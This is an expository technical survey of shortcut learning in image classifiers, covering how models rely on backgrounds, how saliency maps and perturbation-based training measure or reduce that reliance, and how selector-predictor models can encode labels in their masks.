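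Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the researchers did not mention possible shortcuts, the median rating for the flawed model was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Participants clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, only when they knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which tests the influence of a concept the user names. The explanations were somewhat useful for checking a suspected shortcut, but did little to make participants suspect one in the first place.

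### Switching the background correlation on and off

In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) studied a less extreme case. They rendered artificial photographs of 82 German traffic signs. In the correlated datasets, each sign stood where German traffic rules make it most likely, so wildlife warnings appeared in the countryside and warnings about children in town. In the uncorrelated datasets, the surroundings were random. They made each version with three levels of variation in camera angle, which gave six datasets with 41,000 training images each.

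They then measured what share of the saliency fell on the sign. They used Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that hides different combinations of pixel blocks, and Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a late layer of the network. These are the results for signs photographed from the front.

| Network | SHAP, random surroundings | SHAP, correlated | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, correlated |
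|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

Correlated training usually moved some saliency to the background, but the shift was small under SHAP, and Grad-CAM showed the opposite for ConvNeXt-Small. The type of network made more difference than the correlation did. A ResNet-50 trained with the correlation had a higher share of its saliency on the sign than a ConvNeXt-Small trained without it, so nobody could tell from that share alone which network had learned from a biased dataset.

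The SHAP share on the sign also depended on the task. It rose by 3 to 8 percentage points when Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape. They suggest that a network has to use the edge between the sign and its surroundings to tell circles from triangles, which would be a legitimate reason to use pixels outside the sign. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to separate, which may explain part of the rise.

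Accuracy hardly changed when the backgrounds were randomised. ConvNeXt-Small, trained on correlated frontal images, was correct on 99.89% of test images with the usual surroundings and 99.80% with random ones. This isn't surprising, because the signs were easy to recognise, and knowing whether a sign is in town or countryside isn't enough to tell which of the 82 signs it is. The experiment therefore shows how saliency scores respond to a weak background cue. A cue as strong as a hospital tag might produce a clearer shift.

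### Measuring background use directly

Counting a network's errors after changing the background does not require interpreting a saliency map. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran the classic version of this test in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, and cut the objects out of their scenes. They tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet and five trained on the nine classes.

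| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 91.0–96.8% | 86.7–97.6% |
| Background only | 11.9–20.7% | 41.5–45.7% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 69.7–85.4% | 76.2–91.0% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 56.1–77.6% | 54.2–78.0% |

Random guessing would give 11% accuracy on the background-only images. The third row is a control, because cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background lowers accuracy even when the background suits the object. The effect of a misleading background is therefore the difference between the last two rows, which was 6 to 14 percentage points for the networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for the others. More accurate networks were better at using backgrounds, but also better at coping with misleading ones.

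Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network trained on the original nine-class photographs needed the background for about 35% of the images, meaning that it classified the full photograph correctly but failed when the object was put on a random background. "Needed" is probably too strong, because most random backgrounds came from another class and supplied evidence against the correct label. The network might have classified some of these objects correctly on plain grey. When the researchers chose the worst background for each object, the network predicted the background's class for 87.5% of the objects.

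When they removed objects, they also covered the gap with a repeated strip of the surrounding scene, because an image-completion network might have restored evidence of the object. The shape of the gap can also reveal the object. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on background-only images, apparently because the size of the removed rectangle gave it a clue.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested newer networks on 1,137 ImageNet photographs after removing the objects and filling the gaps with an inpainting network, under human supervision. Six representative models still named the missing object in 13.3% of cases on average, while guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most closely related to the right one. The supervision should have caught cases where the inpainting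 network obviously painted the object back in, but it may have missed subtle traces.

Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds that varied in how closely they were related to the object. They measured relatedness by how similarly ten classifiers represent the object's class and the background's class. All 35 models became less accurate as the backgrounds became less related, losing 9 to 19 percentage points in total. A minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings, had the opposite effect. The curves were different when relatedness was measured by word meanings or by a dictionary-like hierarchy, so the steady decline depends on how one defines relatedness.

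In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tested 18 versions of CLIP and related models. They used an image editor to create 33,000 images of objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings. One common version of CLIP was on average 23.78 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. Its accuracy fell by more than 50 points for three classes and by close to zero for three others.

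Reliance on backgrounds explains only part of this fall. Agarwal and colleagues traced each error to the object or the background by grouping similar image patches and blocking the model's attention to one group at a time. On the images with new settings, they attributed 14% to 36% of errors to the background, depending on the model. When they made the object smaller, the share rose to between 28% and 51%. Many of the other errors were confusions between similar categories, such as two apes, the chimpanzee and the siamang.

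But their sorting relies on a saliency map, so it has the same weakness as a mask. If the map for a wrong answer lies mostly on the object, they attribute the error to the object, even if the background determined which of two similar apes the model chose. Their figures for background errors may therefore be too low. The accuracy figures have a separate problem, because the image editor may have altered some of the objects along with their backgrounds.

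Backgrounds can also help or hinder models that produce text about images. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA recognised 62% of objects in their full scenes and 71% with the scene masked out, while InternVL recognised 91% in full scenes and 76% without them. A mask showing just the object would hide both effects.

### A background cue that has moved

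Inside a network, information about the background moves to other positions. Wang and Lu traced this movement using images from UrbanCars and Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. For each image x, they made a copy with one cue removed, such as the same bird against a different background, and ran the classifier on both.

They then returned to the original image and, at one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the image without the cue. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations from the two runs and M marks the cue's position, the mixed activations are

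(1 − M)⊙h⁺ + M⊙h⁻

The rest of the network processes this mixture as usual. Wang and Lu measure how much of the cue's effect disappears:

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

If removing the water from the photograph lowers the score for "water bird" from 10 to 6, and replacing the activations at some layer lowers it to 7, then W is 3/4. A value of 1 means that the replacement removes all of the water's effect on the score, and 0 means that it removes none.

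The replacement worked well in early layers. In most cases, the cue's traces spread beyond its original position before W fell and stayed low. Wang and Lu call the point where W falls and stays low "lock-in". On Waterbirds, the median lock-in depth was 57% of the way through a vision transformer and 61% through a ResNet-50. On UrbanCars, it was 62% and 66%. Between 86% and 93% of image pairs showed a stable lock-in.

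Some of this follows from the networks' design. The vision transformer takes its answer from a single global token that collects information from the whole image, so replacing the activations for image patches at the very end cannot change the answer. The informative finding is how early the replacement stops affecting the answer. Wang and Lu also kept only pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowered the score, so the percentages describe what happens to a background cue once a network uses it, not how often networks use one.

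They used the finding to build a correction that replaces the cue's activations before lock-in and leaves the classifier frozen. It raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. But it needs a mask of the cue, so someone must already suspect the background.

Lock-in affects heatmaps from late layers more than it affects masks of input pixels. Grad-CAM assigns importance to positions in a late layer, where the activations at the bird's position may already contain information about the water. A heatmap can therefore centre on the bird even when the decision depends partly on the water. EXP-CAM's noise replaces pixels before the first layer, so it removes the water before any information about it can spread. If the label stays the same, the bird's pixels are sufficient with that fill, but testing whether the water is also sufficient requires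 removing the whole bird.

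## Training a classifier to ignore perturbed backgrounds

EXP-CAM's robustness term cannot stop a classifier from using a shortcut, because the classifier is frozen. A similar penalty can do so if it updates the classifier's parameters and a person or segmentation tool marks the pixels that should not matter. The shortcut is then perturbed even if a mask search would have kept it.

### The training objective

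Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, begin with training images in which someone has marked the irrelevant pixels, such as a coloured patch next to a skin lesion. Let q be 1 at a marked pixel and 0 elsewhere. For an image x with the correct label y, their loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + q⊙d), y), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong or low-confidence prediction, d is a change of at most ε to any pixel value, and α is a weight. The first term trains the classifier on the original image. The second trains it on the same image with only the marked pixels changed, in the way that most increases the penalty.

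The label y is the correct label, whereas EXP-CAM uses the classifier's own prediction, so this loss does not preserve the classifier's mistakes. But the perturbation d is added to the marked pixels and does not replace them, so if d is weak, most of the shortcut stays visible.

Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network, so Heo and colleagues test three substitutes. The first averages the loss over random Gaussian changes. The second uses projected gradient descent, the attack described earlier, with seven steps per image. The third passes ranges of pixel values through the network, as a formal verifier does, and trains on the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. These bounds are quick to compute but become too loose in deep networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend them only for networks with fewer than about four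 layers.

They compare all three with an older method by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), which adds the penalty

λ‖q⊙∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. It is also a simple saliency map, so this penalty trains the classifier to keep that map blank over the marked pixels.

### What the toy classifier would learn

Suppose a person marks the leash and the grass as irrelevant in the toy photograph, and the noise is strong enough to hide both. The original classifier gives the dog 2 points, one short of the threshold, so it mislabels the noisy image. Training can correct this by raising the dog's weight from 2 to 3.

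The result is the second toy classifier, which recognises the dog on any noisy background but still labels a leash on an empty lawn "dog". Training with noise has enabled it to recognise a dog without the leash and grass, but has not necessarily stopped it from relying on them, because no training image showed them without a dog.

An attack can create such an image. If the training set includes an empty street labelled "not dog", with the whole scene marked as irrelevant, the attack can add a leash and some grass until the score reaches 3. The classifier then mislabels the image, and training can correct the error only by reducing the weight on the leash or the grass, or by raising the threshold. This requires marking irrelevant pixels in images of both classes and allowing changes large enough to draw a leash.

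The skin images that Heo and colleagues use do not meet the first condition. The task is to separate cancerous from harmless lesions, and the coloured patch appears beside about half of the harmless lesions and none of the cancerous ones. The markings cover the patch where it is present. The perturbations can therefore disguise a patch beside a harmless lesion but never add one beside a cancerous lesion.

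### Why noise fails against many copies of a clue

Heo and colleagues analyse a small regression problem that shows another weakness of random noise. The model has to predict a number y from D + 1 features. The first D are shortcuts, and in the training data each of them equals y exactly. The last is the true feature, which equals y plus a random error with variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to every shortcut. The best linear model then has the weights

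each shortcut: 1/(D + K)

true feature: K/(D + K)

With K = 10 and a single shortcut, the true feature has a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91, so the noise works well. With 90 shortcuts, the true feature's weight falls to 10/100, or 0.1. Each shortcut has a weight of 0.01, but their weights add up to 0.9.

This is because independent errors cancel when averaged. One noisy shortcut has an error variance of 1, compared with 0.1 for the true feature. But the average of 90 noisy shortcuts has an error variance of 1/90, or about 0.011, which makes it nine times as precise as the true feature. Relying on the shortcuts is therefore still the best use of the data.

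The proof considers only the noisy inputs, but the full training objective also includes the clean ones, on which the shortcuts have no error. Counting both equally would lower the true feature's weight further, to about 0.05. Stronger noise would raise that weight. If the noise variance were 100, the same calculation on noisy inputs alone would give about 0.92.

Many image shortcuts are redundant in this way. Thousands of pixels in a lawn carry the same information about its colour, so a network can recover that colour by averaging over them. This is also why a network may tolerate noise that looks severe to a person.

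An attack can push every pixel in the same direction, so the effects add up instead of canceling out. In the example with 90 shortcuts, raising each one by 1 changes the prediction by 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, while independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically changes it by only about 0.095. Heo and colleagues present the example as a limitation of robust training in general, but the proof covers only random noise. They argue less formally that in a deep network with many irrelevant pixels, an attack may fail to find the worst change, and training then leaves some of the shortcut in place.

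### Results on digits, leaves and skin

The experimental results are consistent with this analysis. In Decoy-MNIST, a handwritten digit appears next to a block of equal size, with their sides chosen at random. The block's colour reveals the label in the training images but matches a different, randomly chosen label in the test images. In the leaf dataset, the task is to detect whether a plant is diseased, and ordinary networks use the nutrient solution behind the leaf. For the test, Heo and colleagues replaced that background with a constant colour. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

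| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Attacks | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Certified bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Attacks and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Noise had little effect on Decoy-MNIST, where half of the image repeats the same clue. On the skin images it made no measurable difference, since the result varied by 6.6 percentage points between runs. It helped on the leaf images. Heo and colleagues suggest that even simple noise destroys the misleading features in the nutrient solution because they are small and unstable.

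The most surprising result is the increase from about 50% to 95% on Decoy-MNIST when attacks and the gradient penalty were combined, because neither came close to 95% alone. On the skin images, the combination took about seven times as long as ordinary training, compared with 4.9 times for attacks and 2.3 times for the gradient penalty.

The combination did not need careful tuning, though. Its worst-group accuracy stayed above 86% when the attack size varied from 1 to 5, or the weight of the gradient penalty from 0.1 to 5. It failed only at extreme settings, with accuracy falling from 95.8% to 30.0% when the attack size was reduced from 3 to 0.1, and to 57.2% when the gradient penalty was almost removed. Heo and colleagues chose the settings using validation images in which the colour no longer matched the digit. Someone with only biased images could not have chosen them this way, because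 a classifier that relies on the colour does very well on those images.

On the skin data, training with attacks and the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 70.4%. The ordinary classifier had probably treated the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. It would then have misclassified many harmless lesions, and identified some cancers only because they had no patch. Removing a shortcut can therefore increase the number of missed cancers, even when average accuracy across the groups improves.

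Heo and colleagues also fine-tuned a network on photographs from six ImageNet classes, in which people had marked the misleading regions. Noise in those regions lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network from 96.4% to 87.5%, but lowered that of the network trained with attacks and the gradient penalty only from 94.6% to 93.8%. On the leaf images, however, the strongest background noise reduced the worst-group accuracy of the combined method to 50.8%, about what guessing would give, and that of ordinary training to 22.0%.

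### A gradient that is small at one point

The gradient penalty also has a weakness, because it measures the classifier's slope only at the training images. Suppose a shortcut has strength u and the classifier's output depends on it as sin²(πu). If every training image has a u of 0, 1 or 2, the slope at each image is zero, so the penalty is zero too, even though the output rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to 0.5.

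Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model with two features. A gradient penalty makes that model insensitive to the shortcut only if the model is very smooth overall, and smoothing also weakens its response to useful features. For robust training, they prove that the change in output caused by the shortcut is at most proportional to the largest gap between any value of the shortcut and the nearest value at which training has made the loss small. If training covers every value, this gap is zero and the shortcut has no effect. The proofs concern Gaussian processes, a class of statistical models that are easier to analyse than deep networks, so they help explain the experiments but don't guarantee that an image classifier will behave the same way.

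Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address the weakness by penalising the largest gradient anywhere near the training image:

λ · max ‖q⊙∇f(x + q⊙d)‖, over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

In the example with sin²(πu), the slope reaches π at u = 0.25, so the penalty is large once ε reaches 0.25. If the gradient never exceeds a small value δ within a distance ε, a change of size ε to the marked pixels alters the output by at most δ × ε.

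The maximum is again impractical to compute, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it with random samples, an attack or certified bounds. Their version of Decoy-MNIST has only a small grey patch in one corner, so it is much easier than Heo and colleagues' version. These are Ghitu and colleagues' worst-group accuracies.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST (corner patch) | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
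| Ordinary | 22.39% | 52.53% | 51.66% |
| Gradient penalty at the image only | 85.43% | 64.80% | 63.00% |
| Bounds and gradient penalty, as in Heo and colleagues | 88.05% | 75.97% | 70.91% |
| New penalty, random samples | 88.92% | 66.45% | 78.15% |
| New penalty, attack | 89.51% | 79.20% | 66.65% |
| New penalty, certified bounds | 94.70% | 82.25% | 71.52% |

The version with certified bounds did best on two of the three datasets. Random samples did best on the skin images. This seems to contradict the earlier results for noise, but the two methods use randomness differently. Heo and colleagues average the loss over several noisy samples, while this method keeps only the sample with the largest change in gradient, so harmless samples do not dilute its effect. Random sampling was also unreliable. Its worst-group accuracy on the leaves had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points.

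Marking pixels by hand takes a lot of work, so Ghitu and colleagues tested what happens when markings are missing or wrong. They report that their method works with markings on only 20% of the training images. Wrong markings did more harm than missing ones. Shrinking the marked region had little effect, but enlarging it did the most damage, because it then covered part of the object and trained the classifier to ignore real evidence.

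### Giving the object a new background

Another way to make the background uninformative is to replace it with a different real one. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, first train a small network to separate objects from backgrounds. It learns from a few hundred images in which a person has labelled each square of a coarse grid as object or background. A second network fills the hole that the object leaves. During training, the system resizes, moves or rotates each object and pastes it onto a background from another image.

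Unlike adding noise, replacing the background can produce evidence that was missing from the training set. An image of a waterbird over a forest, for example, shows a classifier that forests do not mean "land bird". Replacing the background also changes the image by far more than the small distances that most attacks allow.

The method was most useful when the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. The original Waterbirds training set includes 184 land birds over water and 56 waterbirds over land. Roder and Schweighofer trained networks with and without these images.

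| Training method | Worst-group accuracy with exceptions | Worst-group accuracy without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Giving more weight to the worst group (Group DRO) | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Filling in either the object or the background, using exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Background swapping reached 92.2% without the exceptions, 13.1 points above the next best method. That method comes from *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021). It trains the classifier to keep its label when the background changes and to lose confidence when the object disappears. The second requirement directly addresses cases like a leash on an empty lawn. The method needs the object's outline in every training image, whereas Roder and Schweighofer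 used coarse labels for 287 images.

The quality of the fill made little difference. Using scrambled pixels or the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. The outlines mattered more. Performance fell sharply when the labels left out squares that contained only part of the bird, but including too much background did almost no harm. This agrees with the results of Ghitu and colleagues, where the damaging mistake was also to treat part of the object as irrelevant.

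The Waterbirds result may overstate the benefit of background swapping. That dataset consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the training images that swapping produces closely resemble the test images. On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs in various landscapes, the gains varied. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 72.5% in one test and from 51.3% to 64.3% in another, but stayed at about 89% in the easiest. CLIP, which was not trained on these images, had higher worst-group accuracy than background swapping in three of the six tests, but scored only 31.5% on Waterbirds.

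### Training without marking anything

All these methods require some information about which pixels are irrelevant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, try to avoid this requirement by perturbing the regions that the classifier relies on most. For a photograph of a goose, their method chooses a similar class, such as coot, and searches for regions whose removal shifts the prediction towards that class. It weakens those regions with a mixture of blur, coarse colour and the average colour, and trains the classifier to still predict "goose". It discards any altered image that the classifier no longer labels correctly.

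The aim is to make the classifier use more of the available evidence, so that it can recognise the goose by its wings when its head is hidden. With CLIP's image encoder frozen and only a new final layer trained, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.44% to 77.14%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, accuracy rose from 31.63% to 49.67%. With the search alone it reached only 34.77%, so most of the gain came with the choice of fill. For a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the artistic images rose by less than two points.

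These tests show better generalisation to new styles, but they don't show that the method removes shortcuts. It could even strengthen one. In the original toy classifier, the leash and grass score 3 without the dog. If the search weakened the dog, the label would stay the same, and the method would train the classifier to answer "dog" from the leash and grass. If the search weakened the leash instead, training would favour reliance on the dog. Chen and colleagues' method includes no information about which of these is desirable, so the outcome depends on what the classifier already uses.

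Ordinary adversarial training has a similar limitation, because it perturbs the whole image, including the object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) studied its effect using RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. They added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much accuracy fell. Adversarially trained ResNets were more sensitive to the background, relative to the object, than normally trained ones.

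The comparison is relative, so a network may have become less sensitive to both the object and the background and still have shifted towards the background. One possible explanation is that small attacks destroy the fine details that distinguish similar objects but leave the broad colours of a lawn or the sea. Roder and Schweighofer found a similar effect with heavy data augmentation, which blends images and changes their colours. When the Waterbirds training set contained no birds on atypical backgrounds, augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. Robustness training does not reliably reduce dependence on the background unless it distinguishes the background from the object.

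### What each method must know in advance

Even a perfect outline does not help with a shortcut that has no region of its own. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* includes two medical examples. In Camelyon17, tissue images from two hospitals have different colour casts, which affect the entire image. In the Follicles dataset, the task is to judge an ovarian follicle's maturity, and the shortcut is the follicle's size. Nobody could mark either shortcut as irrelevant pixels without also marking the object.

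The study therefore compares methods that work in other ways. Each training set except Follicles had just 800 images, with eight in each minority group, where the images contradict the shortcut. Group DRO focuses training on the groups with the highest loss. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut and penalises sensitivity to it.

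Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses a generative model to alter each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the classifier has responded to an irrelevant feature, and the altered image joins the training set with its original label. The table shows the average accuracy over the groups, with each group weighted equally. In "Squares", the shortcut is the brightness of the background, and in "Smiling", it is the opacity of a watermark.

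| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17, exceptions rare in both classes | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, exceptions rare in one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

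CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine experiments, including three of the four that the table leaves out. It made no difference in one version of Camelyon17. CFKD's teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. In practice the teacher would have to be an expert, and similar results would depend on that expert making few mistakes. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had only 32 images for retraining in every dataset except Follicles.

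The other three methods require labels that show which training images contain the shortcut. The researchers tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, which groups saliency maps by similarity so that a person can look for suspicious strategies, but they report no results with SpRAy labels for four of the nine experiments. A method that depends on saliency maps to find the shortcut can thus fail before the correction begins.

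Choosing settings was also difficult because most validation sets contained only two images from each minority group. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to compare similar methods. Heo and colleagues avoided this problem on Decoy-MNIST by breaking the correlation in the validation set, but that requires knowing the shortcut.

| Method | What someone must provide |
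|---|---|
| Noise, attacks, bounds or a gradient penalty | The irrelevant pixels in the training images |
| Robust feature attribution | The same, but possibly for only a fifth of the images |
| Background swapping | Coarse object labels for a few hundred images |
| Group DRO | The shortcut's presence or absence in every training image |
| DFR and RR-ClArC | The same for a representative subset |
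| CFKD | A reliable teacher to judge altered images |
| Weakening the regions that the classifier relies on | Only the ordinary class labels |

Background swapping assumes that no part of the background is relevant to the task, even though it appears to need little knowledge. Marking particular regions is more flexible, but it doesn't suppress unmarked shortcuts. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that, as earlier research found, suppressing one of several shortcuts in a dataset can make a classifier rely more on the others.

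### Better explanations and better behaviour

A saliency map may look cleaner after such training, but the Decoy-MNIST results are a reason not to treat this as proof that the classifier has improved. Heo and colleagues divided the size of the gradient over the coloured block by its size over the digit.

| Training method | Gradient over the block | Block relative to digit | Worst-group accuracy |
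|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 46.2% |
| Certified bounds | 6.7 | 0.05 | 47.6% |

By the first measure, the gradient penalty had almost eliminated the shortcut, and its saliency map would look thousands of times cleaner than the map from certified bounds. By the second measure, certified bounds were about five times better. Yet the two classifiers performed almost equally badly on their worst groups. The gradient penalty had reduced sensitivity to the digit as well as the block, so its small gradient came partly from the classifier responding weakly to everything.

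Ghitu and colleagues saw a similar effect on the skin images. They measured how much the gradient could vary over the patch relative to the rest of the image. The simple gradient penalty had the lowest ratio, which should indicate the least dependence on the patch, but its worst-group accuracy was 63.00%, lower than that of any of their new methods. They attribute this to the classifier having become insensitive to both regions.

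On the leaves, the gradient penalty moved the saliency entirely onto the plant, but concentrated it in a small area. Training with certified bounds spread the saliency over more of the leaf and gave higher worst-group accuracy. Both maps would pass if the only test were whether the highlighted pixels lay on the object. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg likewise found that attention to the object only weakly predicted how well a classifier generalised.

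A direct test on the skin images was more revealing. Heo and colleagues took images of harmless lesions with a coloured patch and painted over the patch with its average colour so that it resembled skin. This did not change the correct answer.

| Training method | Accuracy with the patch | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99.0% | 62.2% |
| Certified bounds | 98.5% | 81.6% |
| Bounds and gradient penalty | 99.6% | 82.5% |

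All three methods trained the classifier to ignore changes to the patch, yet accuracy fell by 17 to 37 percentage points when the patch was removed. Results varied by as much as 17 points between runs, and without a figure for ordinary training, we can't tell how much the methods helped. Even so, the classifiers clearly still used the patch. Heo and colleagues suggest that the attacks often missed the worst change within the permitted range, which would explain why training with certified bounds worked better.

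## Training a model that chooses its own mask

Most ways of retraining a classifier to ignore a shortcut need someone to mark the irrelevant pixels or label the affected images. In another design, the model chooses which pixels to use. One network, the selector, takes the whole image as input and outputs a mask. A second network, the predictor, receives only the pixels in the mask and predicts the label. Researchers train the two together, rewarding correct labels and penalising large masks. Much of this work is on text, where the selector picks words instead of pixels.

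The predictor never receives the complement, so changing the complement cannot change its output if the mask stays the same. The design therefore passes EXP-CAM's robustness test automatically. The predictor is also trained on masked images, so it is less likely than a frozen classifier to react unpredictably to the outline of a mask. But the selector receives the complement, and its choice of mask can depend on it.

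### How a mask can carry the label

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with photographs of boats and islands. Suppose there are 100 of each, and all 200 show both sea and sky, so sea is no evidence for either class. If the selector sends only the sea from boat photographs and only the sky from island photographs, the predictor can label all 200 correctly even though no mask contains a boat or an island. The selector has already classified each photograph and encoded the label in its choice of mask.

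Unlike a shortcut, a code is not in the dataset before training. In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) call a shortcut a "feature correlation" and a code a "mask correlation". Snow in photographs of wolves is a feature correlation. A selector that includes a hyphen from every negative review and never from a positive one creates a mask correlation. They note that remedies for mask correlation do little about feature correlation.

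The selected features can encode the class without meaning anything themselves. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that shows the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. An image selector could do the same with single pixels in opposite corners. Sufficient subset training, which left about five pixels of each MNIST digit, may allow a similar code.

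### Randomising the mask

Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, produced such a code in an experiment. Their selector minimises

β · I(masked image; image) − I(masked image; label)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and β is a weight. The objective favours masks that reveal little about the image but a lot about the label. Zhmoginov and colleagues point out that a code does this very well. With two classes, the selector can leave the mask empty for one class and show a few uninformative pixels for the other.

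The experiment used the MNIST digits 0 to 4, with four solid rectangles added to each image. The trained masks selected rectangles and often left out the digit altogether, yet the predictor was correct about 99% of the time. Enlarging each mask with a randomly placed rectangular window revealed more of the image and hid nothing, but accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. It fell because the predictor was relying on the pattern of the mask.

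Retraining only the predictor on the enlarged masks raised accuracy for the worst digit to 70.3%. Some of that recovery may have come from the windows, which sometimes reveal part of the digit. When Zhmoginov and colleagues used random windows throughout training, the masks moved onto the digits, and accuracy with random windows stayed above 93% for every digit.

Random windows can disrupt codes that depend on what the mask hides. If a window reveals some sky in a boat photograph, "sea but no sky" is no longer a reliable signal. A selector could still learn a code that works despite the windows, for example by repeating it across the image. Like EXP-CAM's noise, the windows have no effect on a watermark inside the mask.

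### Testing what the selector leaves out

A code leaves the real evidence outside the mask. Yu and colleagues use this to detect it, by adding a third network that predicts the label from the complement. The selector now has to help the first predictor and hinder the second. In their notation, R is the selected text, Rᶜ is the rest, and Y is the label, and they require

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label and h is a chosen margin. The first-word code fails this test because nearly the whole text remains in the complement.

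They tested the idea on beer reviews with a standard selector and one that classified the full text before choosing any words. Classifying first made the second selector more accurate but also made a code easier to learn. In the table, precision is the share of selected words that people had also marked as relevant, when the selector picked 10% of a full review. The other columns come from a harder version of the task, which used only sentences about the beer's appearance.

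| Selector | Precision | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Standard, with third network | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Classifies first | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Classifies first, with third network | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The third network made little difference to the standard selector, but it repaired most of the damage to the other selector. Even then, accuracy from the unselected words was 73.6%, compared with 51.3% for a predictor given no words, so a lot of evidence was still outside the selection.

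For images, this safeguard can bring more background into the mask. If a leash usually accompanies a dog, the third network can recognise "dog" from the leash, so the selector has to include the leash too. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital. A selector that had to hide this information from the third network would need to include nearly the whole image in its mask. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also select irrelevant words that happen to correlate with the label.

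*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* proposes a less demanding condition: the complement should add no information about the label once the selection is known. If the dog is in the mask, the leash adds nothing and can be left out. With this condition, the overlap between the selected words and the words people had marked improved by up to 13.7% over earlier methods. But the condition fails when a shortcut is perfect. If every dog in the dataset wears a leash and no other animal does, the leash alone determines the label, so the dog can be left out instead.

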